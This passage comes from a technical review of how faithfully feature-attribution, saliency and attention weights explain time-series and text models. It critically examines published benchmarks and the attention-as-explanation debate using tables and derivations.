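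The paper's alternative starts from a graph of the trained model in which each past reading and each forecast value is a node. An arrow runs from a reading to a forecast if the forecast still depends on that reading once all the other readings and forecasts are known. The arrows never lead back to their starting point, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. An explanation is DAG-faithful if the graph it implies encodes the same conditional independencies as the model's graph. Its scores must therefore depend only on how the model behaves on data that can occur, and an input must score zero if it adds nothing once the others are known.

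Suppose today's pollution level is half of yesterday's plus random variation. Model 1 forecasts tomorrow's level as today's, and Model 2 forecasts it as today's minus yesterday's. On average, each extra unit of pollution yesterday goes with a rise of 0.5 in the first forecast and a fall of 0.5 in the second. A score based on yesterday's level alone therefore has the same absolute size for both models, although Model 1 does not use yesterday's level. The size of such a score does not show whether a model uses an input.

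The second scenario removes the random variation, so that today's level is always exactly half of yesterday's. Model 3 adds to Model 1 a multiple of (today − half of yesterday), which is always zero. The two models therefore agree on all real data, but the slope of Model 3 with respect to yesterday's reading is not zero, and every gradient-based method in the paper's tests gave that reading a positive score. The paper counts these scores as errors because yesterday's reading adds nothing once today's is known. By the same rule, today's reading gets no arrow either, because yesterday's level determines it. The criterion thus removes every copy of a perfectly redundant input, which leaves the graph empty here even though the forecast varies with the data.

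The experiments are small and do not entirely fit the theory. The paper sketches a proof that SHAP, in either of its main variants, must give yesterday's reading a nonzero score in a case like Model 1, but its own test of KernelSHAP gave 0.00. Two methods designed for time series, FIT and WinIT, made the opposite error, scoring the reading at zero in Model 2, which does use it. The paper did not test attention weights and dismisses them in a clause, on the ground that they have no formal connection to conditional independence.

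The paper also explains the failure inconsistently. Its abstract attributes the failure to the way methods compute their scores, not to the use of single numbers, while a later section calls it representational. The paper's definition of the graph supports the abstract's explanation. Arrows run only from inputs to forecasts, never between inputs, so the graph for a single forecast is a list of the inputs that matter. One number per input can represent that list, with zero for inputs that don't matter. A graph showing how wind affects tomorrow's particle levels through carbon monoxide would need more, but the paper does not define one.

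The argument therefore has less force against claims about selection alone than it first appears. If hard selection has removed a column from a fixed deployed model, that column has no arrow, so "the model does not use this column" is correct. A selector that kept only today's pollution for Model 1 would be DAG-faithful. The reverse inference fails, because a selected input can have a flat curve or repeat what the other inputs contain. In TabNet, even a column with a zero in every mask may have an arrow, because it can influence the masks.

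## Tests on synthetic data where the relevant inputs are known

No theorem covers the weights of a recurrent selector, so evidence about them has to come from experiments. On real data, researchers cannot check whether a method selected the right variables, because nobody knows which ones are relevant. With synthetic data, they generate the data from a rule they chose, train a model on it, and check whether the method selects the inputs in the rule. Qin and colleagues' shuffled stock prices and Pad and colleagues' noise columns were partial versions of this test, since they combined real data with inputs known to be useless.

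### What recovering the inputs can show

Methods are usually scored on precision (the share of the chosen inputs that appear in the rule) and recall (the share of the rule's inputs that the method chooses). If a rule uses eight inputs and a method picks ten, six of which are in the rule, its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.75.

However, an explanation is supposed to describe the model, and the rule describes only the data. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, point out that a model may not need every informative input to predict correctly. A faithful method would then omit the rule's unused inputs and lose recall. Conversely, a method that only measured correlations between inputs and target, without using the model at all, could get a perfect score.

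Success on these tests is good evidence that a method finds useful inputs, but only indirect evidence that it identifies the inputs the model uses. Some failures are more conclusive. If a model is accurate and the output cannot be predicted accurately without a certain input, the model must use that input, so a selection that omits it is wrong.

Synthetic series are also much simpler than real ones. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) places a single unbroken pattern in random noise, and uses such simple data to rule out other causes of its results. In the Beijing data, many inputs overlap. Conditions can also change after training, and *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports that many explanation methods for time series are sensitive to such shifts. Passing a synthetic test is best seen as a minimum requirement.

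Scores from different papers are hard to compare because each study builds its test data from scratch, as Baer (2026) notes in *xaitimesynth*. This also lets developers choose a rule for generating the data that suits their own method. Baer's software package generates series with a pattern at a known place and computes standard scores.

### A nearly invisible term in the m-AFS test

Cao and colleagues tested m-AFS, which multiplies a weight for each variable by a weight for each time step, on data from this rule:

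$$Y_t = X_{1,t-1}X_{2,t-2} + X_{3,t-5} + X_{4,t-1} + X_{4,t-4} + X_{4,t-5} + X_{4,t-7} + X_{4,t-8} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Each of the six variables is drawn at random from a fixed range, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a little Gaussian noise. $X_5$ (100 to 200) and $X_6$ (65 to 85) do not appear in the rule. Cao and colleagues generated 5,000 samples and used windows of ten steps, which gives 4,991 windows. A method has to find the eight relevant inputs among 60 combinations of variable and lag.

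The terms contribute very unequally to the output's variance. The variance of a uniform variable is its range squared divided by 12, so the variance of $X_3$ is $5^2/12$, or 2.08. Assuming independent draws, the terms' shares are as follows.

| Term | Range | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $X_1X_2$ | 2 to 5, 10 to 30 | 733.3 | 52.3% |
| Each of the five $X_4$ terms | 30 to 70 | 133.3 | 9.5% |
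| $X_3$ | 5 to 10 | 2.08 | 0.15% |
| Noise | | 0.1 or less | under 0.01% |

A model could ignore $X_3$ and still explain 99.85% of the variance. The correlation between $X_3$ and the output is only 0.039. In a sample of this size, the largest correlation among the 52 irrelevant inputs would typically be about 0.035 by chance, so a filter that scores inputs one at a time could easily rank a useless input above $X_3$. In m-AFS, $X_3$ at lag 5 also competes in a softmax with $X_4$ at the same lag, which has 64 times the variance. Recovering $X_3$ would therefore mean that the network had fitted the large terms almost perfectly and that its weights also reflected the small remaining variation.

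It would be less impressive compared with a method that fits all the inputs together. An ordinary linear regression on the 60 inputs should estimate the coefficient of $X_3$ as 1 with a standard error of about 0.05, because the other inputs account for nearly all the remaining variance.

The published evidence is one heat map per method, with darker cells for inputs that the method ranks higher. Cao and colleagues compared m-AFS with Fisher's score, ReliefF, a method based on the $\ell_{2,1}$ norm, and a random forest. They write that m-AFS finds "all the most relevant time stamps", which would be true even if it had missed $X_3$. They also write that none of the other methods identifies both the variables and the lags.

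A picture is a poor way to settle the main question, whether $X_3$ at lag 5 outranks all 52 irrelevant inputs. Shades of colour from one data set show neither its exact rank nor how often the result would recur. Its rank over twenty new data sets would be far better evidence. It is also a little suspicious that every rival method failed, since each $X_4$ term is large enough for a simple regression to find. Fisher's score and ReliefF are designed for class labels, and the account of the experiment does not explain how Cao and colleagues applied them to a continuous target.

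### TabNet on Syn1 to Syn6

Arık and Pfister tested TabNet, which computes a new sparse mask for every case, on six synthetic tables with 10,000 training samples each. In Syn1 to Syn3, the same columns matter for every case. In Syn4 to Syn6, the relevant columns vary from case to case. In Syn4, for example, the value of $X_{11}$ determines whether the output depends on $X_1$ and $X_2$ or on $X_3$ to $X_6$.

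The table shows the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). "Global" is a network that receives only the globally relevant columns, as if they were known in advance. INVASE is an earlier per-example method that trains separate networks for selecting and predicting.

| Method | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
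| No selection | 0.578 | 0.789 | 0.854 | 0.558 | 0.662 | 0.692 |
| Global | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.858 |
| INVASE | 0.690 | 0.877 | 0.902 | 0.787 | 0.784 | 0.877 |
| TabNet | 0.682 | 0.892 | 0.897 | 0.776 | 0.789 | 0.878 |

TabNet performs far better than a network without feature selection and about as well as INVASE. The evidence for choosing columns per example is weaker than I would expect from the design of Syn4 to Syn6.

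TabNet clearly outperforms global selection only on Syn6, where it leads by 0.020. Its leads of 0.002 on Syn4 and 0.005 on Syn5 are smaller than the variation between runs.

These figures measure how well each model predicts, so they give little evidence of whether the masks are right. The gap between the top two rows shows that irrelevant columns hurt prediction at this sample size, so a network with a high AUC must be suppressing them somehow, though not necessarily in its masks. A tree ensemble, which has no masks, reached 0.899 on Syn3, slightly above TabNet.

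Arık and Pfister published pictures of the masks for Syn2 and Syn4. On Syn2, the weights on irrelevant columns are almost all zero. On Syn4, one mask concentrates on $X_{11}$, and columns outside the relevant groups get almost no weight. But the pictures come from different models than the AUCs do. Arık and Pfister trained these models on 10 million samples instead of 10,000, with wider layers and more training steps, because this gave sharper masks. Ten million rows is about 24 times the size of the entire Beijing data set. The pictures show that TabNet's masks can find the right columns when data are plentiful, but they don't show how good the masks are at the sample size in the table.

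### Benchmarks that score attention weights

The most direct test of attention in recurrent forecasters is *Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions* by Barić, Fumić and colleagues (2021). They built ten data sets of increasing complexity. The simplest contain constant series or series that depend only on their own past. In others, one series drives all the rest, or the value of one series determines which rule generates the next step. The last two come from a chaotic equation and a physical model of interacting spins on a grid.

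Barić and colleagues trained four networks with built-in attention and compared the attention weights with the known links between series. The networks were DA-RNN; IMV-LSTM, Guo and colleagues' network with a separate block of the hidden state for each variable; seq2graph, which uses GRUs; and TCDF, which uses convolutions.

Most of the networks predicted well and consistently, but their explanations were often wrong. Only IMV-LSTM had both satisfactory predictions and correct explanations. On the simulated physical and statistical systems, its explanations improved as the data became more complex.

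This supports Guo and colleagues' argument that mixing the variables in the hidden state makes the weights unreliable, but the four networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. DA-RNN failed even though it applies attention to the inputs, before any mixing. FocusLearn's published equations also mix the variables, so its weights may be unreliable too, and these data sets would be a good place to test them.

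A later test concerns time steps more than variables. For *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention*, Delibasoglu and Heintz (2025) generated eight data sets in which the relevant variables and lags are known. In one, only lags 71 to 77 of two variables affect the target. They report that the attention weights of their own network, CrossScaleNet, were the best at locating the important time steps. Its attention works on stretches of time, so this result is not evidence that attention can pick out variables.

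### Saliency that vanishes in LSTMs

Most synthetic benchmarks for time series test saliency, not attention. In its simplest form, saliency is the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to an input, which measures how fast the output changes with that input. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) showed how saliency can fail in an LSTM.

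Suppose the network reads $T$ steps and then computes an output $S$. By the chain rule, the saliency of the readings at step $t$ is

$$R(\mathbf{x}_t) = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial \mathbf{h}_T}\left(\prod_{i=t+1}^{T}\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_i}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{i-1}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_t}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}\right|.$$

Only the product in the middle grows longer as $t$ moves further into the past. Some terms in each of its factors contain a recurrent weight matrix, and these terms die out over many steps if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1. What remains of each factor is approximately

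$$\mathbf{o}_i \odot \left(1-\tanh^2(\mathbf{s}_i)\right) \odot \mathbf{f}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{o}_i$ is the output gate, $\mathbf{s}_i$ the memory cell and $\mathbf{f}_i$ the forget gate. All three parts are at most 1, so the product shrinks. If every factor is 0.9, 35% of the saliency is left after 10 steps and 0.06% after 70.

The derivation shows only that saliency can vanish. It assumes small recurrent weights. It also applies the output gate and the tanh term at every step, although the memory cell passes its contents on through the forget gate alone. With a forget gate of 0.99, about half of the signal along that path remains after 70 steps.

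Ismail and colleagues used noise with 100 variables and 100 time steps. They added 1 to a block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, placing the block early, in the middle or late. The table gives the overlap between the saliency map and the data, with the network's accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
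| LSTM with max pooling | 0.002 (99.9%) | 0.001 (100%) | 0.002 (100%) |
| LSTM with attention over hidden states | 0.048 (100%) | 0.048 (100%) | 0.045 (100%) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

The plain LSTM's saliency map had zero overlap with the early block because the network had evidently not learned to use that block; its accuracy was close to chance. The zero for the middle block is better evidence of a problem with the map, because the LSTM was right 98.6% of the time there, which it could only manage by using the block. The overlap score is crude, though. It compares saliency with the absolute values of the data, including noise, so even a perfect map scores below 1. Small gradients also lower the score, even when they are in the right places.

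Input-cell attention, the proposed remedy, gives the LSTM a weighted combination of all the readings so far at each step, instead of only the newest ones. With $X_t$ as the matrix of readings up to step $t$, the new input is

$$M_t = A_tX_t, \qquad A_t = \text{softmax}\left(W_2\tanh(W_1X_t^\top)\right).$$

The last step then connects directly to every earlier reading, so the derivative no longer has to pass through the whole chain. When the position of the block varied between samples, however, this method's accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 100% for attention over hidden states. The weights in $A_t$ apply to whole time steps, so any information about individual variables comes from the gradients. These results therefore do not validate attention weights as measures of a variable's importance.

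Ismail and colleagues checked the effect on brain scans by letting each recording continue into a rest period, which carried no information about the task. Of the inputs ranked in the top tenth by the LSTM's saliency map, more than 70% came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the inputs that the input-cell network ranked highest lowered it by 6%. The LSTM was therefore using earlier readings that did not rank highly in its saliency map.

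This problem affects FocusLearn less than it affects a plain LSTM, because FocusLearn averages over all time steps and so has a short path to the early ones. Its deployed model contains no LSTM, so the problem does not affect its curves.

### The right hour but the wrong variable

The 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues is much broader. It has 70 synthetic data sets, made by combining ten layouts of informative cells with seven ways of generating the background series. Each sample has 50 variables and 50 time steps. The networks were an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a Transformer. The benchmark compared ten saliency methods with a random ranking, including plain gradients, several versions of SHAP, and methods that replace or shuffle inputs, but it did not include attention weights.

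The main results cover only models with over 95% accuracy, which makes failures easier to interpret. To avoid giving the model unrealistic data, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked cells with new samples from the original distribution, which they knew because they had created it. They then measured the loss of accuracy, along with precision and recall weighted by the size of the saliency values.

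The choice of network affected precision and recall more than anything else, and no saliency method was clearly better than the rest. For the LSTM, removing the cells that a method ranked highest lowered accuracy about as much as removing randomly ranked ones. In most cases, the methods that caused the steepest falls in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall was not a reliable sign of a good explanation.

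Across networks, the methods usually found the right time steps but marked almost every variable within them as important. With air pollution data, for example, a method might correctly identify 3 a.m. as the critical hour but mark rain, ozone and wind all as important. The same methods worked well when Ismail and colleagues gave the whole series to an image network or rearranged it into a single long series. The problem arises when time and variables are separate dimensions, and the researchers leave the mathematical reason as an open question.

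Their correction, temporal saliency rescaling, handles the two dimensions in turn:

1. Mask all variables at one time step and add up the changes in the saliency map. The total is the relevance of that time step.
2. For each time step above a threshold, mask one variable at a time and add up the changes again. The total is the relevance of that variable.
3. Multiply the two numbers to get the score for that variable at that time.

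With plain gradients on a TCN, the correction raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for a fixed block in the middle and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving one. Even with these gains, the scores are still low. The correction also takes far more computation. If a tenth of the 50 time steps pass the threshold, one explanation requires about 300 saliency maps.

m-AFS also multiplies two such scores, although it learns both during training. The benchmark is a reason to test the two parts separately, since a method can do well on time and badly on variables, and variable selection depends on the latter.

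### Planted distractors and groups of variables

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorMoE*, generated four data sets of series with four variables and 128 time steps, in which short waves or bumps determine the class. Two of the data sets also contain strong patterns unrelated to the class, one per series in one data set and three per series in the other.

AnchorMoE, the paper's own network, adds up contributions from segments of the series. With one distractor, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.799, compared with 0.734 for integrated gradients, the best of the other methods, and 0.392 for a random ranking. With three distractors, the corresponding scores were 0.746, 0.657 and 0.396. In a data set with one short pattern and a weak background signal, plain gradients scored 0.148, below the 0.199 of a random ranking. But the ground-truth labels mark only stretches of time,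 not variables, so a method could get a perfect score without identifying the variable that carried the pattern.

Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, come closer to variable selection. Their target depends on groups of variables during particular stretches of time, and one version adds distractors, which correlate with the relevant patterns but do not affect the target. They score each method by intersection over union, the number of cells shared by the explanation and the true pattern divided by the number in either. With distractors, their method scored 0.451, SequenceSHAP came second with 0.350, and KernelSHAP, which treats each cell separately, scored 0.089. Kim and Park acknowledge that the comparison may favour their method, because they built the true patterns from the same kind of units that it uses.

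Neither of these 2026 comparisons included attention weights. Xie and colleagues mention them only to argue that they reflect how information is routed, not what causes a prediction, and Kim and Park compared only versions of SHAP. Neither benchmark therefore tests how well attention-based selection handles a conspicuous but irrelevant variable, although adding this test would take little more than training one more network on the existing data.

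## Tests that change the attention weights of a trained model

Researchers can also test attention on real data, where nobody knows the true rule, by changing only the attention weights in a trained network. If the weights show which inputs a prediction depends on, changing them should change the prediction. When very different weights give the same prediction, it is hard to argue that the original weights explain it. A changed prediction is less conclusive because, although it shows that the network depends on its weights, the weight on one input may still carry the influence of other inputs.

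Most of these tests use text. A recurrent network processes a review word by word, as it would process the Beijing data hour by hour, so a weight on a word corresponds to a weight on a time step rather than on a variable.

### Attention compared with gradients and deleted words

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained LSTM classifiers on film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital discharge summaries. One medical task was to tell whether a patient's anemia was acute or chronic, and another was to recognise summaries with the diabetes code. Each LSTM read the text in both directions. Attention then combined the hidden states into one vector, and an output layer used that vector to make the prediction.

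They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the size of the gradient, which is the simplest form of saliency, and the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the output when they deleted the word. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Each cell has two figures, one for each class in the task.

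| Data set | Average words | LSTM: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | No recurrence: attention and gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| SST (film reviews) | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
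| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.42 means that attention and gradients order 71% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. A τ of 0.81 means they agree on about 90% of pairs. The last column is for a simpler network in which each hidden state depends on a single word. This network classified the texts about as well as the LSTM but was much worse at answering questions.

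Gradients are an imperfect measure of a word's importance, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. They also concede that a long text contains many irrelevant words, whose arbitrary ranking could lower τ. But gradients and leave-one-out effects generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the LSTM's attention, even though that comparison included the same irrelevant words.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

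Jain and Wallace kept each text's hidden states fixed, shuffled its attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was tiny even though one word had held a large share of the weight. In one negative film review, for example, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", and the network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

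They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In the same review, the search moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets of weights to 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, they found adversarial weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum.

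The diabetes task was an exception, because changing the weights changed the output when the network recognised a diabetic patient. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the summary reveal the diagnosis, so the prediction fails once those words lose their weight. Attention may therefore be more trustworthy when the evidence is concentrated in a few places than when it is spread over a whole text.

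Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that a weight shows the importance of the hidden state it multiplies, regardless of which words shaped that state. They set selected weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1, because the summary vector would otherwise shrink in a way that never occurred in training. In their main models, which apply attention to the sentences of a document, they separately zeroed the largest weight and a random one. In 84 to 90% of documents, depending on the data set, neither change altered the predicted class.

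Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the model's predicted class changed. This often took fewer removals when they followed the attention ranking than when they used a random order. But in ten of the 16 models that mixed neighbouring words before the attention layer, over half of the test documents needed fewer removals with a gradient ranking than with the attention ranking. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, which seems a fairer summary of the evidence than Jain and Wallace's title, "Attention is not Explanation".

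### Why mixing could produce the contrast

Jain and Wallace suspect that the hidden states cause the mismatch, since each one may contain information from every word while the heat map assigns its weight to just one. The chain rule shows how this could happen. If the summary vector is $\mathbf{c} = \sum_s \alpha_s\mathbf{h}_s$ and the weights stay fixed, the derivative of the output with respect to word $t$ is

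$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t} = \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial \mathbf{c}}\sum_s \alpha_s\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_s}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}.$$

In the network without recurrence, only the term with $s = t$ remains, so word $t$ acts only through its own weight $\alpha_t$. In the LSTM, a word acts through every state it has influenced. Suppose the state at "waste" has a weight of 0.1, the state at the next word "of" has a weight of 0.8, and "waste" has influenced both states equally. "Waste" then acts through states with a total weight of 0.9, but the heat map gives it a weight of 0.1.

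Part of the contrast comes from computing the gradients with the attention weights fixed. In the formula, $\alpha_t$ is then a factor of the simpler network's gradient, so some correlation between them is built in. The leave-one-out comparison doesn't hold the weights fixed, and its correlation was still about 0.375 higher on average without recurrence.

Mixing also explains why shuffling has so little effect. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, rewrite the output, before its conversion to a probability, as

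$$\sum_i \alpha_i\left(W\mathbf{h}_i + b\right).$$

The model's output is a weighted average of the outputs that each hidden state would give on its own, so no choice of weights can take it outside their range. If three states alone would give probabilities of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, the prediction will be between 0.90 and 0.92 whatever the weights. Tutek and Šnajder found something close to this in an ordinary LSTM trained on news articles. Its hidden states on their own gave an average probability of 0.89, even though most words in an article give little indication of its topic.

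### The reply of Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the adversarial search. The search adjusts the weights directly, bypassing the layer that computes them, and does so separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so the search's success is unsurprising and doesn't show that any one trained network would produce the weights it finds. They also argue that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

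In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. In one, they trained the same LSTM with all attention weights held equal. On the two news tasks, this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by less than 0.01. They dropped these tasks because attention made too little difference to the model's performance for there to be anything to explain.

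Another test measured how much attention weights vary without an adversary, by training eight networks from different random starting values. The weights stayed similar on SST but varied widely on the texts of patients without diabetes, so finding different weights for those texts with an adversary is less significant than it seems.

The other two tests are more informative. The guide test imposes a trained LSTM's attention weights on a simple network that sees each word in isolation. The adversarial test trains a complete network to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. The table gives the F1 scores.

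| Model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM with learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM trained with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
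| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights clearly contain information about which words matter for the task. This is evidence that the weights are useful, but it doesn't show that they faithfully explain the LSTM's predictions. The LSTM had also processed the whole text before it set the weights.

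The adversarial networks support Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. On all four data sets, an adversary's F1 score was within 0.01 of the original's, while its attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.41 to 0.51 on average. For a network trained only to copy the predictions, with no reward for different weights, the divergence was 0.04 to 0.10. So ordinary training rarely leads to such different weights, but a network can have them and predict just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for one true account of the model.

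Their results are also good evidence for mixing. On IMDB, the adversarial LSTM had an F1 score of 0.905, but the simple network scored only 0.700 when guided by the same attention weights. The weights emphasized words that were poor evidence on their own. The LSTM could still predict well because its hidden states at those words contained information from the rest of the review.

The two papers partly disagree about what an explanation is. The existence of alternative attention weights is a serious objection to a claim about what the network relies on, but not to an explanation that only has to be plausible.

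### Training the network so that its weights matter

If mixed hidden states are the problem, one remedy is to make them less alike. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) measured their similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states in the text. A conicity of 1 means that all the states point the same way. Ordinary LSTMs had values from 0.43 to 0.77. The value on the anemia task was 0.46, compared with 0.02 for vectors with random directions.

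Mohankumar and colleagues tested two modified LSTMs. The Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new state its component along the mean of the earlier states. The Diversity LSTM adds conicity to the training loss as a penalty. On the anemia task, the Diversity LSTM reduced conicity to 0.09 and raised accuracy from 88.5 to 90.1%. Its accuracy on SST fell from 81.8 to 80.0%, and the Orthogonal LSTM's accuracy on the diabetes task fell by five points. The new attention weights matched gradients more closely, and shuffling them changed the predictions more. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, adds that the Diversity LSTM shortened the excerpts needed to justify a prediction.

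Conicity is an imperfect target, though. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity of 0.995, but an output layer that uses only the second number would produce opposite outputs from them. Low conicity makes the weights more likely to affect the output, but each state can still mix information from many words, so the state at "waste" may not be mainly about "waste".

Tutek and Šnajder addressed that link directly. In one variant, called tying, they penalised the squared distance between each hidden state and the vector of its own word. In another, they hid some words during training and had the network predict them from its hidden states. The table shows the F1 score in per cent and how many points it fell when they equalised or shuffled the trained network's attention weights.

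| Data set and training | F1 | Loss with equal weights | Loss with shuffled weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB, ordinary | 88.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| IMDB, tying | 87.1 | 56.2 | 43.3 |
| IMDB, hidden words | 87.5 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SST, ordinary | 84.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| SST, tying | 83.5 | 7.0 | 18.0 |
| SST, hidden words | 82.8 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| Anemia, ordinary | 92.4 | 21.6 | 22.4 |
| Anemia, tying | 91.3 | 31.4 | 27.6 |
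| Anemia, hidden words | 89.7 | 35.0 | 37.7 |

The networks became much more dependent on their attention weights, with a small loss of accuracy. The sizes of the falls in score need careful interpretation, because an F1 score can drop to zero merely because a network stops predicting the positive class. Attaching the word's own vector to the hidden state without a new training objective made little consistent difference. In preliminary experiments, adding layers to an ordinary LSTM made it less dependent on the weights, the opposite of the effect of tying. With three layers instead of one, shuffling the weights lowered the score on IMDB by only 1.4 points, as expected if every layer mixes the words further.

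On the anemia task, an already trained network lost 21.6 points when its attention weights were made equal, while the network that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained with equal weights from the start lost only 3.9. So a trained network can depend heavily on its attention even when the task hardly requires any.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) take a third approach in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*. They multiply each weighted hidden state by a second score that depends on the word but not its context. They then delete words in order of importance until the predicted class changes.

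With ordinary attention, the LSTM needed 56% of the words removed and the network without recurrence 41%, which fits the earlier contrast. The new score lowered the LSTM's figure only to 48%, and deleting only the top-ranked word changed the class in 4.8% of texts, down from 6.2%. The new score improved the explanations mainly when words were ranked by attention multiplied by its gradient, where the share of words removed fell from 44% to 20%. That makes sense because the new score can enlarge or cancel an attention weight, and only the gradient reflects this.

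Tutek and Šnajder warn that their method is far from foolproof. If a network fails when its attention weights are shuffled, it depends on those weights. This dependence is necessary for a faithful ranking but not sufficient.

### Removing variables from a medical forecaster

Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, applied this kind of test to attention over variables. CVTA forecasts irregularly timed series, such as the blood tests and vital signs of hospital patients. It isn't recurrent. For each variable, it keeps the latest reading, the recent slope and the time since the last measurement, and gives the variable an embedding of its own. One attention operation combines the latest readings across variables and another combines the slopes. The model adds the two results to the target's last reading:

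$$\hat{y} = \text{last reading} + \text{correction from readings} + \text{correction from slopes}.$$

Each weight in CVTA multiplies information from a single variable, so CVTA avoids the problem in LSTMs of information being mixed before the attention. In this respect it resembles Jain and Wallace's simpler network, and its weights should do fairly well on these tests.

Joshi and Hauskrecht tested a model trained on Physionet, a data set of intensive-care stays with 37 variables. For every forecast, they set the weights of the three most attended variables to zero and rescaled the others so that they added up to 1. The mean squared error rose by 0.0417, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0415 to 0.0420. Removing the three least attended variables changed the error by −0.0000112. They conclude that the weights are "indeed faithful".

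The contrast is enormous, and it does show that the forecasts depend far more on the variables at the top of the ranking than on those at the bottom. But much of it follows from arithmetic. If the removed variables have a total weight of $w$ and a weighted average vector $\mathbf{m}$, the attention's output moves from $\mathbf{c}$ to $\mathbf{c}'$, where

$$\mathbf{c}' - \mathbf{c} = w(\mathbf{c}' - \mathbf{m}).$$

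Removing a tiny weight $w$ has almost no effect. In one creatinine forecast that Joshi and Hauskrecht describe, the top three variables held 0.91 of the weight, and removing them would have multiplied every other weight by 11. The bottom three can have held at most about 0.003, so removing them would have changed very little whether or not the ranking was sensible.

The size of the error also suggests that masking does more than remove useful information. The intact model has an error of 0.00226, while repeating each variable's last reading, with no attention at all, gives 0.00273. CVTA's corrections therefore reduce the error by 0.00047, yet masking three variables adds 0.0417, almost 90 times as much. This makes the masked model about 16 times worse than repeating the last reading. If masking only removed useful information, the corrections should have become less helpful, not far worse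 than no corrections at all. More likely, the rescaled weights, although they still sum to 1, produce combinations that did not occur in training, and the model's corrections become wildly wrong.

Joshi and Hauskrecht say they follow the method of Serrano and Smith, but they leave out the random comparison. Without it, readers can't tell how much removing three randomly chosen variables would harm the forecasts. They also don't compare attention with another ranking, such as one based on gradients, and testing only the two extremes does not evaluate the order in between. The confidence interval is narrow because it is based on many forecasts from one trained model, and it doesn't show how the result would vary if they trained the model again.

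The average also hides large differences between targets. Masking the top three variables multiplied the error by 131 for blood oxygen saturation, but by only 1.19 for troponin I, a marker of heart damage. The weights may be a much better guide for some targets than for others.

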